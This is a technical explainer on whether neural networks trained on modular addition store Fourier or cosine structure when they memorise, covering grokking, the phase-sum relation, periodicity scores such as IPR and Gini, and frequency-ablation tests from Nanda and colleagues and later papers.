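# Fourier and cosine structure in how neural networks memorise training data

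## Memorisation, modular addition and the Fourier basis

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a finite set of examples. Very different weights can achieve this, some by storing the examples one by one and others by computing the rule that produced them. Researchers who studied small networks trained on arithmetic found that the weights encode the learned rule as sine and cosine waves, the building blocks of Fourier analysis. It is less settled whether memorising examples also produces such waves, and nearly all the evidence comes from small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime.

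In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one such network to compute (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, or about 3,830. By the 2,000th pass through the training data, it answered every training pair correctly but few of the remaining 8,900 or so. Accuracy on those remaining pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, then climbed to nearly 100%.

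### Memorising, generalising and grokking

Generalisation means answering correctly on examples that were not in the training set. Memorisation means fitting the training examples in a way that doesn't help with unseen ones. Let ρ be the share of the table used for training (0.3 in the run above), and ξ the share of training labels deliberately replaced with wrong ones. No rule predicts a random wrong label, so a network that reproduces it must have stored it. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found that when ξ is large or ρ is small, networks reach close to 100% accuracy on the training pairs, wrong labels included, but do no better than guessing on the rest. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) use "memorisation" only for fitting wrong labels. That definition is too narrow here, because the network halted at pass 2,000 has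 memorised answers that are all correct.

The definition needs a small exception for mirror images of training pairs. Many of these networks apply the same input weights to both numbers, so (a, b) and (b, a) produce identical outputs, and a network that has stored 5 + 9 also answers 9 + 5. He, Wang and colleagues saw this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), during the memorising phase of a network trained on addition mod 23. The network got the training pairs and their mirror images right but failed on pairs it had not seen in either order.

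Modular addition suits this kind of study because high test accuracy is hard to reach through shortcuts. Liu and Lu point out that in photographs or text, unseen examples share local patterns with the training data, so a good test score may reflect shortcuts. In an addition table, it is much easier to distinguish knowing the rule from knowing the entries.

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training set. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. Their most dramatic example was division mod 97 with half the table used for training (ρ = 0.5). Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimisation steps, while accuracy on the held-out pairs took close to a million. Generalisation took longer with less training data. For the composition of permutations of five objects, removing a further 1% of the data near ρ = 0.25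 to 0.3 lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. The networks never generalised on some tables, including x³ + xy² + y mod 97, where they only memorised the training data even when it covered 95% of the table.

Weight decay, a training term that steadily shrinks all weights and so favours solutions with small ones, strongly influences grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other method of limiting overfitting. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got it in a simpler two-layer network using plain gradient descent and no such method, so weight decay helps but is only sometimes required. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, varied the amount of weight decay on a simpler task with strings of ones and zeros: with too little, the network stayed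 stuck with its memorised answers; with more, it grokked; with more still, training and test loss fell together; and with too much, it learned nothing. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking outside arithmetic, on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a relatively weak form and with a slightly non-standard set-up.

### Any vector is a sum of waves

The number a usually enters the network in one-hot form, as a list of p entries that are all zero except for a 1 in position a. Multiplying that list by a row of weights picks out the weight in position a. In a two-layer network, each hidden neuron therefore has p weights for the first input, one per possible value, and p for the second. It also has p outgoing weights, one per possible answer. For each answer, the network adds up the contributions from all hidden neurons. This gives p scores, called logits, which a final step turns into probabilities.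 Each neuron thus has three lists of p weights, and plotting each list against 0, 1, 2, …, p − 1 shows whether it looks like a wave.

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) makes "looks like a wave" exact. For an odd p it rewrites any list v₀, …, vₚ₋₁ as a constant plus (p − 1)/2 cosines:

vⱼ = m + Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), with k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2.

Here k is the frequency (the number of full cycles the wave makes along the list), Aₖ is the wave's amplitude, and φₖ is its phase (where in its cycle the wave starts). The constant, the (p − 1)/2 amplitudes and the (p − 1)/2 phases make p numbers, as many as in the original list, and no information is lost.

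Take p = 7 and the list v = (1, −1, 0, 2, −1, 0, −1). Its entries add up to zero, so the constant is zero. For frequency 2, multiply each entry vⱼ by cos(2π·2j/7) and add up the products, which gives 2.07. The same with sines gives −2.35. The two squares sum to 9.78, and this is the energy at frequency 2. Frequencies 1 and 3 come out at 3.01 and 15.21. Each amplitude is 2/7 of the square root of the energy, and the ratio of the sine sum to the cosine sum fixes the phase. The result is

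vⱼ = 0.50 cos(2πj/7 − 2.29) + 0.89 cos(4πj/7 + 0.85) + 1.11 cos(6πj/7 − 0.85).

At j = 3 the three terms are 0.46, 0.89 and 0.65, which add up to the expected 2. The table shows this list beside two others.

| List of length 7 | Constant | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, as above | 0% | 11% | 35% | 54% |
| A single spike: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
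| A cosine: (1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Three waves reproduce v exactly, even though it does not look wave-like. Waves can also exactly reproduce a network's random initial weights, as He and colleagues note before tracking how training changes them. Saying that a network "uses Fourier directions" is therefore uninformative without the further claim that a few frequencies carry most of the energy.

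A list has Fourier structure when its energy is concentrated in a few frequencies well beyond what is typical of a random list, and that baseline depends on the list's length. With only three frequencies, a list of independent Gaussian random numbers has on average 61% of its non-constant energy at its strongest frequency, which is more than the 54% that v has at frequency 3. At p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and the corresponding average is about 8%. Scores such as the inverse participation ratio (IPR) measure this concentration. In the fully trained network of Nanda and colleagues, the input weights had appreciable energy at six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers made significant use of five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are called the network's key frequencies.

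### The order of the inputs comes from the task

The result of a DFT depends on the order of the list. Shuffling the entries of the cosine in the table will generally spread its energy over all three frequencies, even though the numbers are the same. A claim about waves in the weights therefore assumes an order on the inputs, and readers can reasonably ask where that order came from.

One-hot inputs carry no information about the order of the numbers. Every one-hot list is equally far from every other, so nothing in the input marks 5 as a neighbour of 6. If an experimenter renamed all the numbers at random, consistently across the data, the network would face the same problem with its weights rearranged, and because those weights start out random, training would go as before. Power and colleagues point out that, for such a network, multiplying the non-zero numbers mod p is therefore the same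 task as adding mod p − 1. With p = 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. If these positions are numbered from 0 to 5, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions mod 6. The number 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product, 12 mod 7 = 5, is at position 5. A network could hold a perfect wave along the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and a DFT taken in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would spread it over several frequencies.

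A formula from Gromov supports the same conclusion. It gives weights that solve any task of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) mod p, such as a² + b² mod p. These weights are cosines of the relabelled inputs f₁(a) and f₂(b), not of a and b themselves.

Adding a fixed number b modulo p moves every number b places round a circle of p positions. Shifting the entries of a wave of frequency k by b places changes its phase by 2πkb/p but leaves its frequency and amplitude the same. An arbitrary list does not keep its form in this way, because its component waves change phase by different amounts. In mathematical terms, the DFT diagonalises the cyclic shifts. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, find these shifts in the statistics that link inputs to answers in modular addition, and conclude that training acts on each frequency almost separately. Other tasks with a group structure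 (a reversible operation that combines two elements into a third) have their own counterparts of sines and cosines, and Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, describe Fourier analysis as the special case for numbers arranged in a circle. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons for a generalised form of modular addition.

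If all the answers in the training set are replaced with random ones, renaming the inputs turns one table into another that was just as likely, so there is no reason for training to favour the order 0, 1, 2, … over any other. A DFT of the weights will still return a spectrum, but it is computed along an order that has no bearing on the task. Random tables are also the typical case. Gromov counts p to the power p² possible tables and remarks that grokking is impossible on the overwhelming majority of them.

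The network halted at pass 2,000 has only memorised, but the 3,830 answers it memorised are correct, so pairs with equal sums share a label. The ring is therefore present in the training data, whether or not the network uses it to produce its answers. This is why one cannot settle by argument alone whether a memorising network contains waves.

### How to add with waves

The rule-based solution resembles reading a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand turns through two angles in succession and full turns drop out. To add mod p, place each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some frequency k, and add the angles by trigonometry:

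cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

with a companion formula for the sine. Then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score equals 1 when c = (a + b) mod p and is smaller for every other c. For p = 7, k = 1 and 3 + 6, the scores for c = 0 to 6 are −0.22, 0.62, 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 and −0.90, and the peak at c = 2 is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that their trained transformer computes in this way.

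A network has no cosine button, however. It can only weight its inputs, add them, apply a fixed function in each hidden neuron and add up the results. Gromov showed how a two-layer network manages with that, and the derivation is short when the fixed function is squaring. Give one hidden neuron the input weights cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂) and the output weights cos(wc + φ₃). On the pair (a, b) the neuron computes

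(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))².

Expanding the square leaves two squared cosines and a cross term, 2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂). The identity 2 cos x cos y = cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) turns the whole into

1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The fourth term contains the sum a + b, and it exists only because of the squaring. A purely linear neuron could never produce it. The output layer multiplies everything by cos(wc + φ₃), and by the same identity the fourth term becomes

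½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃).

The first half is the desired score, except for the leftover phase φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. If that leftover differs at random from neuron to neuron, the contributions cancel and the signal vanishes. If it has some fixed non-zero value, the peak moves away from the right answer. The remedy is to set

φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂,

the phase-sum relation. Every neuron then contributes ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), whatever its own two input phases are.

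Eight unwanted terms remain, and under the relation each still contains a combination of φ₁ and φ₂. For instance, the term in 2a − c contains φ₁ − φ₂, and the term in a + b + c contains 2φ₁ + 2φ₂. If φ₁ and φ₂ are drawn independently and uniformly for each neuron, these combinations are also uniformly random, so the unwanted terms average to zero. Over N neurons, the signal grows like N, while the sum of the unwanted terms grows only like √N.

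One frequency is enough in principle, but the margin is small. At p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap. With the five key frequencies above, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. With all 56, the right answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −½.

Cancellation by chance needs many neurons. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks for p = 97 with ideal cosines and random phases. With squaring, they reached 96% accuracy at 64 neurons and practically 100% at 256. With ReLU, the more common function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they reached 37% and 98%. Deliberately chosen phases need far fewer neurons. Pearce and colleagues spaced them evenly round the circle and proved that, with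 squaring, five neurons of a single frequency are enough for p = 67.

Their network used the same input weights for both numbers, which forces φ₁ = φ₂ and makes the output phase twice the input phase. It also makes the phase φ₁ − φ₂ on the term in 2a − c zero, so that term no longer averages out, and neither does the corresponding term in 2b − c. For a network with all frequencies present, He and colleagues derive false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true peak, so the correct answer still has the highest output.

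Squaring simplifies the algebra, but the solution hardly depends on it. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU on addition mod 23, then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The activation function needs an even part, meaning a component that has the same value at x and −x. Gromov found that trained networks also satisfy the phase-sum relation, with values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ tightly clustered around zero.

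### Claims about waves that are easy to confuse

"Fourier structure" in a memorising network may mean any of three things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

**The weights contain waves.** A DFT of the weights is enough to check this, but it doesn't show how the network behaves. Swaroop trained ReLU networks on addition mod 97 with ρ = 0.3 and ξ = 0.3, and they ended at 0.40% accuracy on unseen pairs, below the 1% expected from guessing. Their most periodic neurons still satisfied the phase-sum relation almost perfectly. A network rebuilt with ideal waves as weights, using the frequencies and phases of the trained ones, reached 95.8%. This is good evidence that the trained weights held the necessary frequencies and phases, but it doesn't show that the trained network used them to produce its answers. Pearce and colleagues mention a small network that began to generalise and then switched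 to memorising while its input weights stayed periodic.

**The network's answers depend on those waves.** Testing this requires removing the waves, or keeping only them, and measuring how the answers change. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss and restricted loss apply these tests throughout training. In their finished network, removing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss, which was already tiny. Such a test needs a control, since removing any large part of a network may do damage. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supplies one for p = 31 by also removing or keeping equal numbers of random frequencies. The answers can also depend on different parts of the weights for different pairs. At ξ = 0.8, Liu and Lu kept only the dominant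 frequency of each neuron and got near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, while the part they discarded still reproduced most of the wrong labels.

**The stored examples are arranged in a wave-like figure.** This claim is about where the network places whole training examples in the space of its hidden neurons, not about the order of the weights along 0, 1, …, p − 1. If n stored examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon, their coordinates are cos(2πj/n) and sin(2πj/n), where j numbers the corners in order. This order comes from the polygon, so the examples could be random and share no rule. In the Fourier algorithm for addition, by contrast, all pairs with the same sum have the same position on the circle for a + b, so at most 113 positions are occupied, however many pairs the training set contains.

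## Measuring wave structure in the weights

A DFT can show whether weights contain waves, but a network with 500 hidden neurons has 1,500 lists of weights, which is too many spectra to judge by eye. Researchers therefore reduce each spectrum, or the spectrum of a whole layer, to one number that is high when a few frequencies contain most of the energy. These measures have very different scales, and their values are hard to interpret without knowing the values for random weights.

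### Three scores and their formulas

Software usually returns the DFT of a list w as p complex numbers ŵ₀, …, ŵₚ₋₁. The constant is in ŵ₀, and |ŵₖ|² is the energy at position k. For a list of real numbers, every frequency appears twice, at positions k and p − k, with equal magnitudes.

The inverse participation ratio comes from physics, where it measures how narrowly a wave is confined. Gromov brought it to modular addition, and Doshi and colleagues use it in the form

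IPR(w) = Σₖ |ŵₖ|⁴ / (Σₖ |ŵₖ|²)², with k = 0, …, p − 1.

If n positions share the energy equally, the IPR is 1/n, so its reciprocal is roughly the number of positions in use. The IPR ranges from 1/p to 1. A pure cosine occupies two positions and has an IPR of 1/2, and only a constant list reaches 1. However, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives an IPR of 1 for the exact cosine solution, which follows from the formula if each pair of positions counts once. The choice of convention can therefore change the IPR of the same weights by a factor of two.

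Swaroop uses a periodicity score, which divides the largest magnitude by the average one:

per(w) = max |ŵₖ| / mean |ŵₖ|, with k = 1, …, p − 1.

The measure leaves out the constant term, so adding the same number to every weight does not change it. It ranges from 1 for a perfectly flat spectrum to (p − 1)/2 for a pure cosine.

The list v = (1, −1, 0, 2, −1, 0, −1) from the previous section has energies of 3.01, 9.78 and 15.21, each appearing twice. Its IPR is 0.21, and its periodicity score is 1.34 out of a maximum of 3 for p = 7. Random lists of this length have an average IPR of 0.24, so the spectrum of v is slightly flatter than that of typical noise.

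The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of incomes, describes a whole weight matrix. Nanda and colleagues apply it to the embedding matrix, which gives each input number its 128 coordinates, and to the matrix that leads from the hidden neurons to the logits. They take the DFT along the p numbers and then combine the coefficients of each wave, across all coordinates or neurons, into one norm (the square root of the summed squares). With the N norms sorted as c₁ ≤ … ≤ c_N, the usual formula is

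G = 1 − 2 Σᵢ (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) · (N − i + ½) / N.

G is 0 if all the norms are equal. If n of the N norms are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, G is 1 − n/N, or 0.91 for five frequencies out of 56.

Scoring a whole matrix and scoring single neurons can give opposite results. In the exact solution for addition, every neuron's weights may form a perfect cosine while the layer as a whole uses all frequencies equally. Each neuron's IPR is then 1/2, but the layer's Gini coefficient is 0. If every coordinate of an embedding instead mixes the same five frequencies in equal parts, each coordinate's IPR is 1/10, but the embedding's Gini coefficient is 0.91. The second case can occur in a transformer because rotating the embedding coordinates does not change the output if the next layer undoes the rotation. Such a rotation can mix the frequencies within each coordinate, but it leaves the combined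 norms, and hence the Gini coefficient, unchanged.

### Values for a cosine, a square wave and noise

The table compares the two single-list scores at p = 97. It includes a square wave because the input weights of Swaroop's ReLU networks were nearly two-valued, jumping between about +A and −A with intermediate values only near the jumps. The scores in the table are calculated directly from the formulas, not taken from the papers.

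| List of length 97 | Strongest frequency's share of the non-constant energy | IPR | Periodicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cosine | 100% | 0.50 | 48 |
| Square wave | 81% | 0.33 | 15.8 |
| Gaussian noise (average) | 9% | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Single spike | 2% | 0.01 | 1 |

For the cosine, two of the 96 magnitudes are non-zero, so the mean is 1/48 of the maximum. A square wave is a sum of cosines at 1, 3, 5, … times its base frequency, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, …. The base frequency holds 8/π², or 81%, of the energy, and summing the series gives an IPR of 1/3. The periodicity score falls much further, from 48 to 15.8, because it uses the mean of the magnitudes rather than the energies, and the many small extra waves raise that mean.

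For Gaussian noise, the energy at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, whose mean square is twice the square of its mean, so the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is about 2/p, or 2/97 for p = 97. The largest of the 48 energies is on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48 = 4.46 times the mean energy. The largest magnitude is roughly 2.4 times the mean magnitude.

Noise therefore doesn't score 1 on the periodicity measure, so the cut-offs should be compared with the score that noise does get. In the network that Swaroop trained on correct labels, 212 of the 256 neurons scored above 12 and count as structured, 37 scored below 5, and 7 fell in between. A score of 5 is about twice the noise level, and fewer than one random list in a million would reach it. If one strengthens a single frequency in a random list until the list scores 5, that frequency holds about a third of the energy, and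 the IPR is about 0.06, three times that of noise. A neuron scoring just below 5 could therefore contain a substantial wave.

Some of the low-scoring neurons probably have weak waves in their weights. Swaroop reports that 238 of the 256 neurons (92.97%) have the same dominant frequency in all three weight lists. These include all 212 structured neurons, so the other 26 are among the remaining 44. At most seven of those 26 are in the middle group, so at least 19 of the 37 low-scoring neurons have a matching frequency. With random weights, such a match would occur in about one neuron in 2,300. This network had already learned the rule, so the weak waves are little evidence about memorisation, but they do show that a low score doesn't prove a neuron's weights are arbitrary.

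Cut-offs also don't carry over from one p to another. At p = 23, the size that He and colleagues used, a perfect cosine has a periodicity score of 11, so no neuron could pass a threshold of 12.

Averaging can also give very different neurons nearly the same score. Doshi and colleagues score each neuron by the mean IPR of its two input lists and its output list. A neuron with cosine inputs and random outputs then scores 0.34, while one with perfect square waves in all three lists scores 0.33. Averaging again over the whole network would hide whether all neurons are moderately periodic or only some are periodic, so their histograms of single-neuron scores are more informative.

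### Structure that the scores miss

All three scores depend on the order of the numbers, because the DFT does. For multiplication mod 97, the natural order can hide a perfect wave. A cosine with one full cycle along the multiplicative order (the successive powers of a suitable number) has an IPR of 1/2 in that order. In the order 0, 1, 2, … (with the value at 0 set to zero), its IPR drops to 0.016 and its periodicity score to 1.6, both below the average for noise. This happens because a complex wave along the multiplicative order has the same magnitude at every non-zero frequency of the natural order, which is a classical result about Gauss sums.

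*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) took the DFT with the numbers in their natural order and found that transformers which had learned multiplication used all frequencies about equally. Fourier Frequency Density, the share of frequencies whose norm exceeds half the largest, fell when networks learned addition but stayed at 1.0 for multiplication, even as test accuracy rose. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which compares the cosine and sine parts at each frequency and is low when one dominates, did fall for multiplication. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* instead rearranged the weights of a 500-neuron network in the multiplicative order, leaving out the number 0. The neurons were then clearly periodic, and their average IPR rose steadily during training.

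The scores also don't depend on phase. Randomising all the output phases of the exact solution would destroy the phase-sum relation without changing any score, so researchers have to check the relation separately. Swaroop checked it in the structured neurons of the network trained on correct labels and found a correlation of 0.9993 between the output phase and the sum of the two input phases.

Measuring only one layer can also miss wave structure in another. Furuta and colleagues froze the embedding at its random initial values, so that it could never become periodic, and the transformers still learned addition, subtraction and multiplication. The matrix leading to the logits acquired its usual Fourier pattern. This is possible because 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can build any function of the input number from them, including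 waves.

A high score also does not mean that the network uses the wave. In the embedding studied by Nanda and colleagues, the sixth frequency contributes to a Fourier score even though the later layers hardly use it. Removing neurons according to their score is a partial check. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting from either the lowest or the highest IPR, and tracked accuracy separately on wrong training labels, correct training labels and unseen pairs. This connects the score to what the neurons do, but the relationship is not always simple. With little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons stored wrong labels but also helped cancel the unwanted terms of the addition formula, a contribution to the general solution that IPR alone would not have revealed.

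### Controls

Random lists of the same length give the noise level, and untrained networks give the same baseline if their initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers. Gromov tracked the average IPR from random initialisation and plotted it alongside the value for the exact cosine solution. The trained network ended noticeably below that value, which he attributes to remaining noise in the weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* likewise shows the IPR histograms of the untrained and trained networks side by side. Readers can judge how periodic an intermediate value is by comparing it with the noise level and the value for the exact solution. Swaroop reports neither random lists nor an untrained network, so the noise level of 2.4 has to be calculated.

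Shuffling the numbers tests whether a peak in the spectrum depends on their order under addition. One keeps the trained weights, rearranges the numbers at random and recomputes the scores. If a high score falls to the noise level, the structure depended on the original order. Unlike a comparison with Gaussian lists, this control preserves the actual weight values. This matters for a neuron that responds strongly to one or two numbers, because its spiky list scores lower than Gaussian noise and the comparison would be misleading. The shuffle must be properly random, because multiplying every number by the same constant mod p only exchanges the frequencies and leaves all three scores unchanged. Swaroop reports no shuffled-order control. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* applies the idea in reverse, starting from an unsuitable order and recovering the one that fits the task.

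For memorisation, the most important control is a network trained on completely random labels (ξ = 1), with the same size, training fraction and weight decay as the network under study. These labels contain no rule, so any concentration above the noise level must come from the training process or the architecture. Swaroop went no higher than ξ = 0.3. With ρ = 0.3 and p = 97, about 1,980 of the 2,820 training pairs then still have correct labels. Doshi and colleagues measured accuracy up to ξ = 0.9, but the IPR histograms for which they state ξ use 0.35 or less. At ξ = 0.35 and ρ = 0.5, more than 3,000 training pairs remain correct. Waves in the weights in either study could therefore come from the correct pairs, even when the network also reproduces the wrong ones.

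## Removing frequencies from the network's answers

High Fourier scores show that the weights contain waves, but not that the network's answers depend on them. Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting chosen waves from the logits and measuring the loss again. They ran the test on copies of the network saved throughout training, including the period when it had only memorised the training data, so the experiment also gives evidence about whether memorised answers depend on particular frequencies.

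### Writing the logits as two-dimensional waves

Their transformer has four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with ρ = 0.3 and a weight decay of 1.

For each of the 113 answers c, the logits on all pairs form a square grid, with a along one side and b along the other. The DFT of a list of 113 numbers uses 113 waves: a constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines. The DFT of a grid uses the product of each of the 113 waves in a with each of the 113 waves in b. There are 12,769 of these products, as many as the grid has cells, so rewriting the grid in terms of them again loses no information.

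The Fourier algorithm for addition uses very few of these products. It scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which for a fixed c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The cosine is cos(wa) cos(wb) minus sin(wa) sin(wb), and the sine is sin(wa) cos(wb) plus cos(wa) sin(wb). Each frequency therefore needs four products, and five frequencies need 20. In the finished network, only 20 of the 12,769 components had a substantial norm across the answers. These were the four products for each of the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

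The same four products can also combine into waves in a − b, depending on their coefficients. Nanda and colleagues checked the coefficients in the hidden-layer directions from which the network reads its answers. In one direction for k = 14, the coefficient of cos(wa) cos(wb) was 44.6 and that of sin(wa) sin(wb) was −43.6. These are nearly equal and opposite, as a wave in a + b requires.

### Deleting waves from the finished network

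Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Deleting any one of the other 51 did no harm. When the researchers deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. (They count the surviving terms as 40 here, but as 20 in their definition of restricted loss.)

Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, behaved the same way, with three or four key frequencies each. With those frequencies removed, their losses were between 6.5 and 11, well above the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Keeping only those frequencies reduced their losses by 70 to 74%.

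For p = 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* ranks the frequencies only by their power in the first-layer weights, without using any data. Otherwise, one could object that the researchers picked the frequencies after studying the network closely. The control averages over 20 random draws of frequencies per network.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted the logits with a weighted sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). With only five adjustable numbers, the fit explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits, which shows that the trained network depends on these waves.

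### Excluded and restricted loss during training

The two deletions give two measures to track over time. The **excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are deleted from the logits. The **restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only the constant and the key-frequency terms for a + b. Pairs with equal sums then receive the same scores, so a training pair has no advantage over an unseen pair with the same sum. Both measures start from the network's outputs on all 12,769 pairs, including those it never trained on.

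Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | rises | flat, still high | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | levels off | drops suddenly | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network answers the training pairs as well as before, but deleting the key frequencies does more and more damage. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network moves smoothly from memorised answers to the Fourier algorithm while its accuracy on unseen pairs remains low. The sum of squared weights also falls during this phase, which they attribute to weight decay. It falls more sharply during cleanup, when the Gini coefficients of the embedding and of the map from neurons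 to logits rise steeply. They interpret this as weight decay removing what remains of the memorised solution.

All five networks finished memorising around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. A run without weight decay never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose.

Restricted loss doesn't fall early on every task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, applied the same split to networks that decide whether two numbers, each with 48 possible values, have the same parity. The rule is a fixed checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so the split becomes a projection. They subtracted the mean logit, multiplied the grid of logits by the checkerboard cell by cell, and added up the products to measure how much of the rule the outputs contain. The restricted logits contain only the mean and this checkerboard component, and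 the excluded logits contain everything except the checkerboard component.

In four runs, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. But brief changes in weight decay made as early as roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90% had an orderly effect on when the networks generalised, so the networks were already changing in ways that neither loss showed.

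### Is the memorised solution spread out?

Using excluded loss to separate memorisation from the rule assumes, as Nanda and colleagues put it, that "the memorizing solution should be spread out in the Fourier domain". If so, removing a few frequencies barely affects memorised answers but ruins answers computed with those frequencies.

The low excluded loss at epoch 1,400 is weak evidence for this assumption, because the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. Different starting weights lead to different key frequencies, and one of the four additional networks ended with 2, 9, 19 and 31. The low loss shows only that the network did not yet depend on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The loss would have been just as low if the memorised answers had depended on frequencies 3 and 20.

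A footnote in the paper describes a better test, which requires no knowledge of the final network. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computes the excluded loss each time and takes the highest value. Nanda and colleagues omit the plots but report that they are "broadly similar" to those for the key frequencies, so even the most damaging single deletion does little harm at the end of memorisation. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that memorised answers don't depend on one or two frequencies.

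This test still leaves some possibilities open. Memorised answers might depend on a larger group of frequencies, with enough overlap that the answers stay correct when any one is removed. They might also depend on waves that the test doesn't remove, such as waves in a alone or products of two different frequencies. The Gini coefficients give some further support, since they stayed relatively flat during memorisation.

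Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured how many directions the solution occupies without using the Fourier basis. They trained transformers of the same design on addition mod 97 and analysed the 29 that generalised. They kept only the strongest directions of each weight matrix and counted how many the network needed to keep its outputs within 10% of the original. The count fell from between 27 and 53 before generalisation to between 8 and 13 afterwards. Four to six frequencies would require about as many, since each needs one sine and one cosine direction, or 8 to 12 in total.

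A memorising network thus uses many more directions than a generalising one, but this doesn't show whether those directions are waves. Mehendale and Chopra also report that the periodicity of the hidden neurons, measured by the IPR, rose in every network that never generalised. So a network's answers could lack strong waves even while waves grow in its weights.

### A lookup table in the Fourier basis

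One can work out exactly how spread out an ideal memoriser would be. The calculation below does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose a lookup table gives a score of H to the correct answer for each training pair and 0 to everything else, including all answers for unseen pairs. How much of this table has the form of the rule, with scores that depend only on d = a + b − c? The correct answer always has d = 0, and each value of d occurs in p² combinations of a, b and c.

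The function of d that best fits the table in the least-squares sense gives each combination the average score of all combinations with the same d. For d = 0, a fraction ρ of the combinations score H and the rest score 0, so the average is ρH. For every other d, the average is 0.

The energy of the table is the sum of its squared scores. The table has ρp² entries of size H, so its energy is ρp²H². The function of d has p² entries of size ρH, so its energy is ρ²p²H², which is a fraction ρ of the table's energy.

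With ρ = 0.3, 30% of the energy of a pure lookup table thus has the form of the addition rule, even though the table performs no addition. For random scores, the share would be about 1/p², or 0.008%, because functions of d account for only 113 of the 1.44 million dimensions. The table's share is about 3,830 times as large, and this factor equals the number of training pairs. The table has this component because its stored answers are correct and the averaging combines all pairs with the same sum.

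The function of d is a single spike at d = 0, so its spectrum is flat. Each of the 56 frequencies holds 2/113 of the spike's energy, and the constant term holds 1/113. Memorisation in a lookup table is therefore spread out, as assumed, in the sense that no frequency stands out. This doesn't imply that the stored answers contain nothing of the rule.

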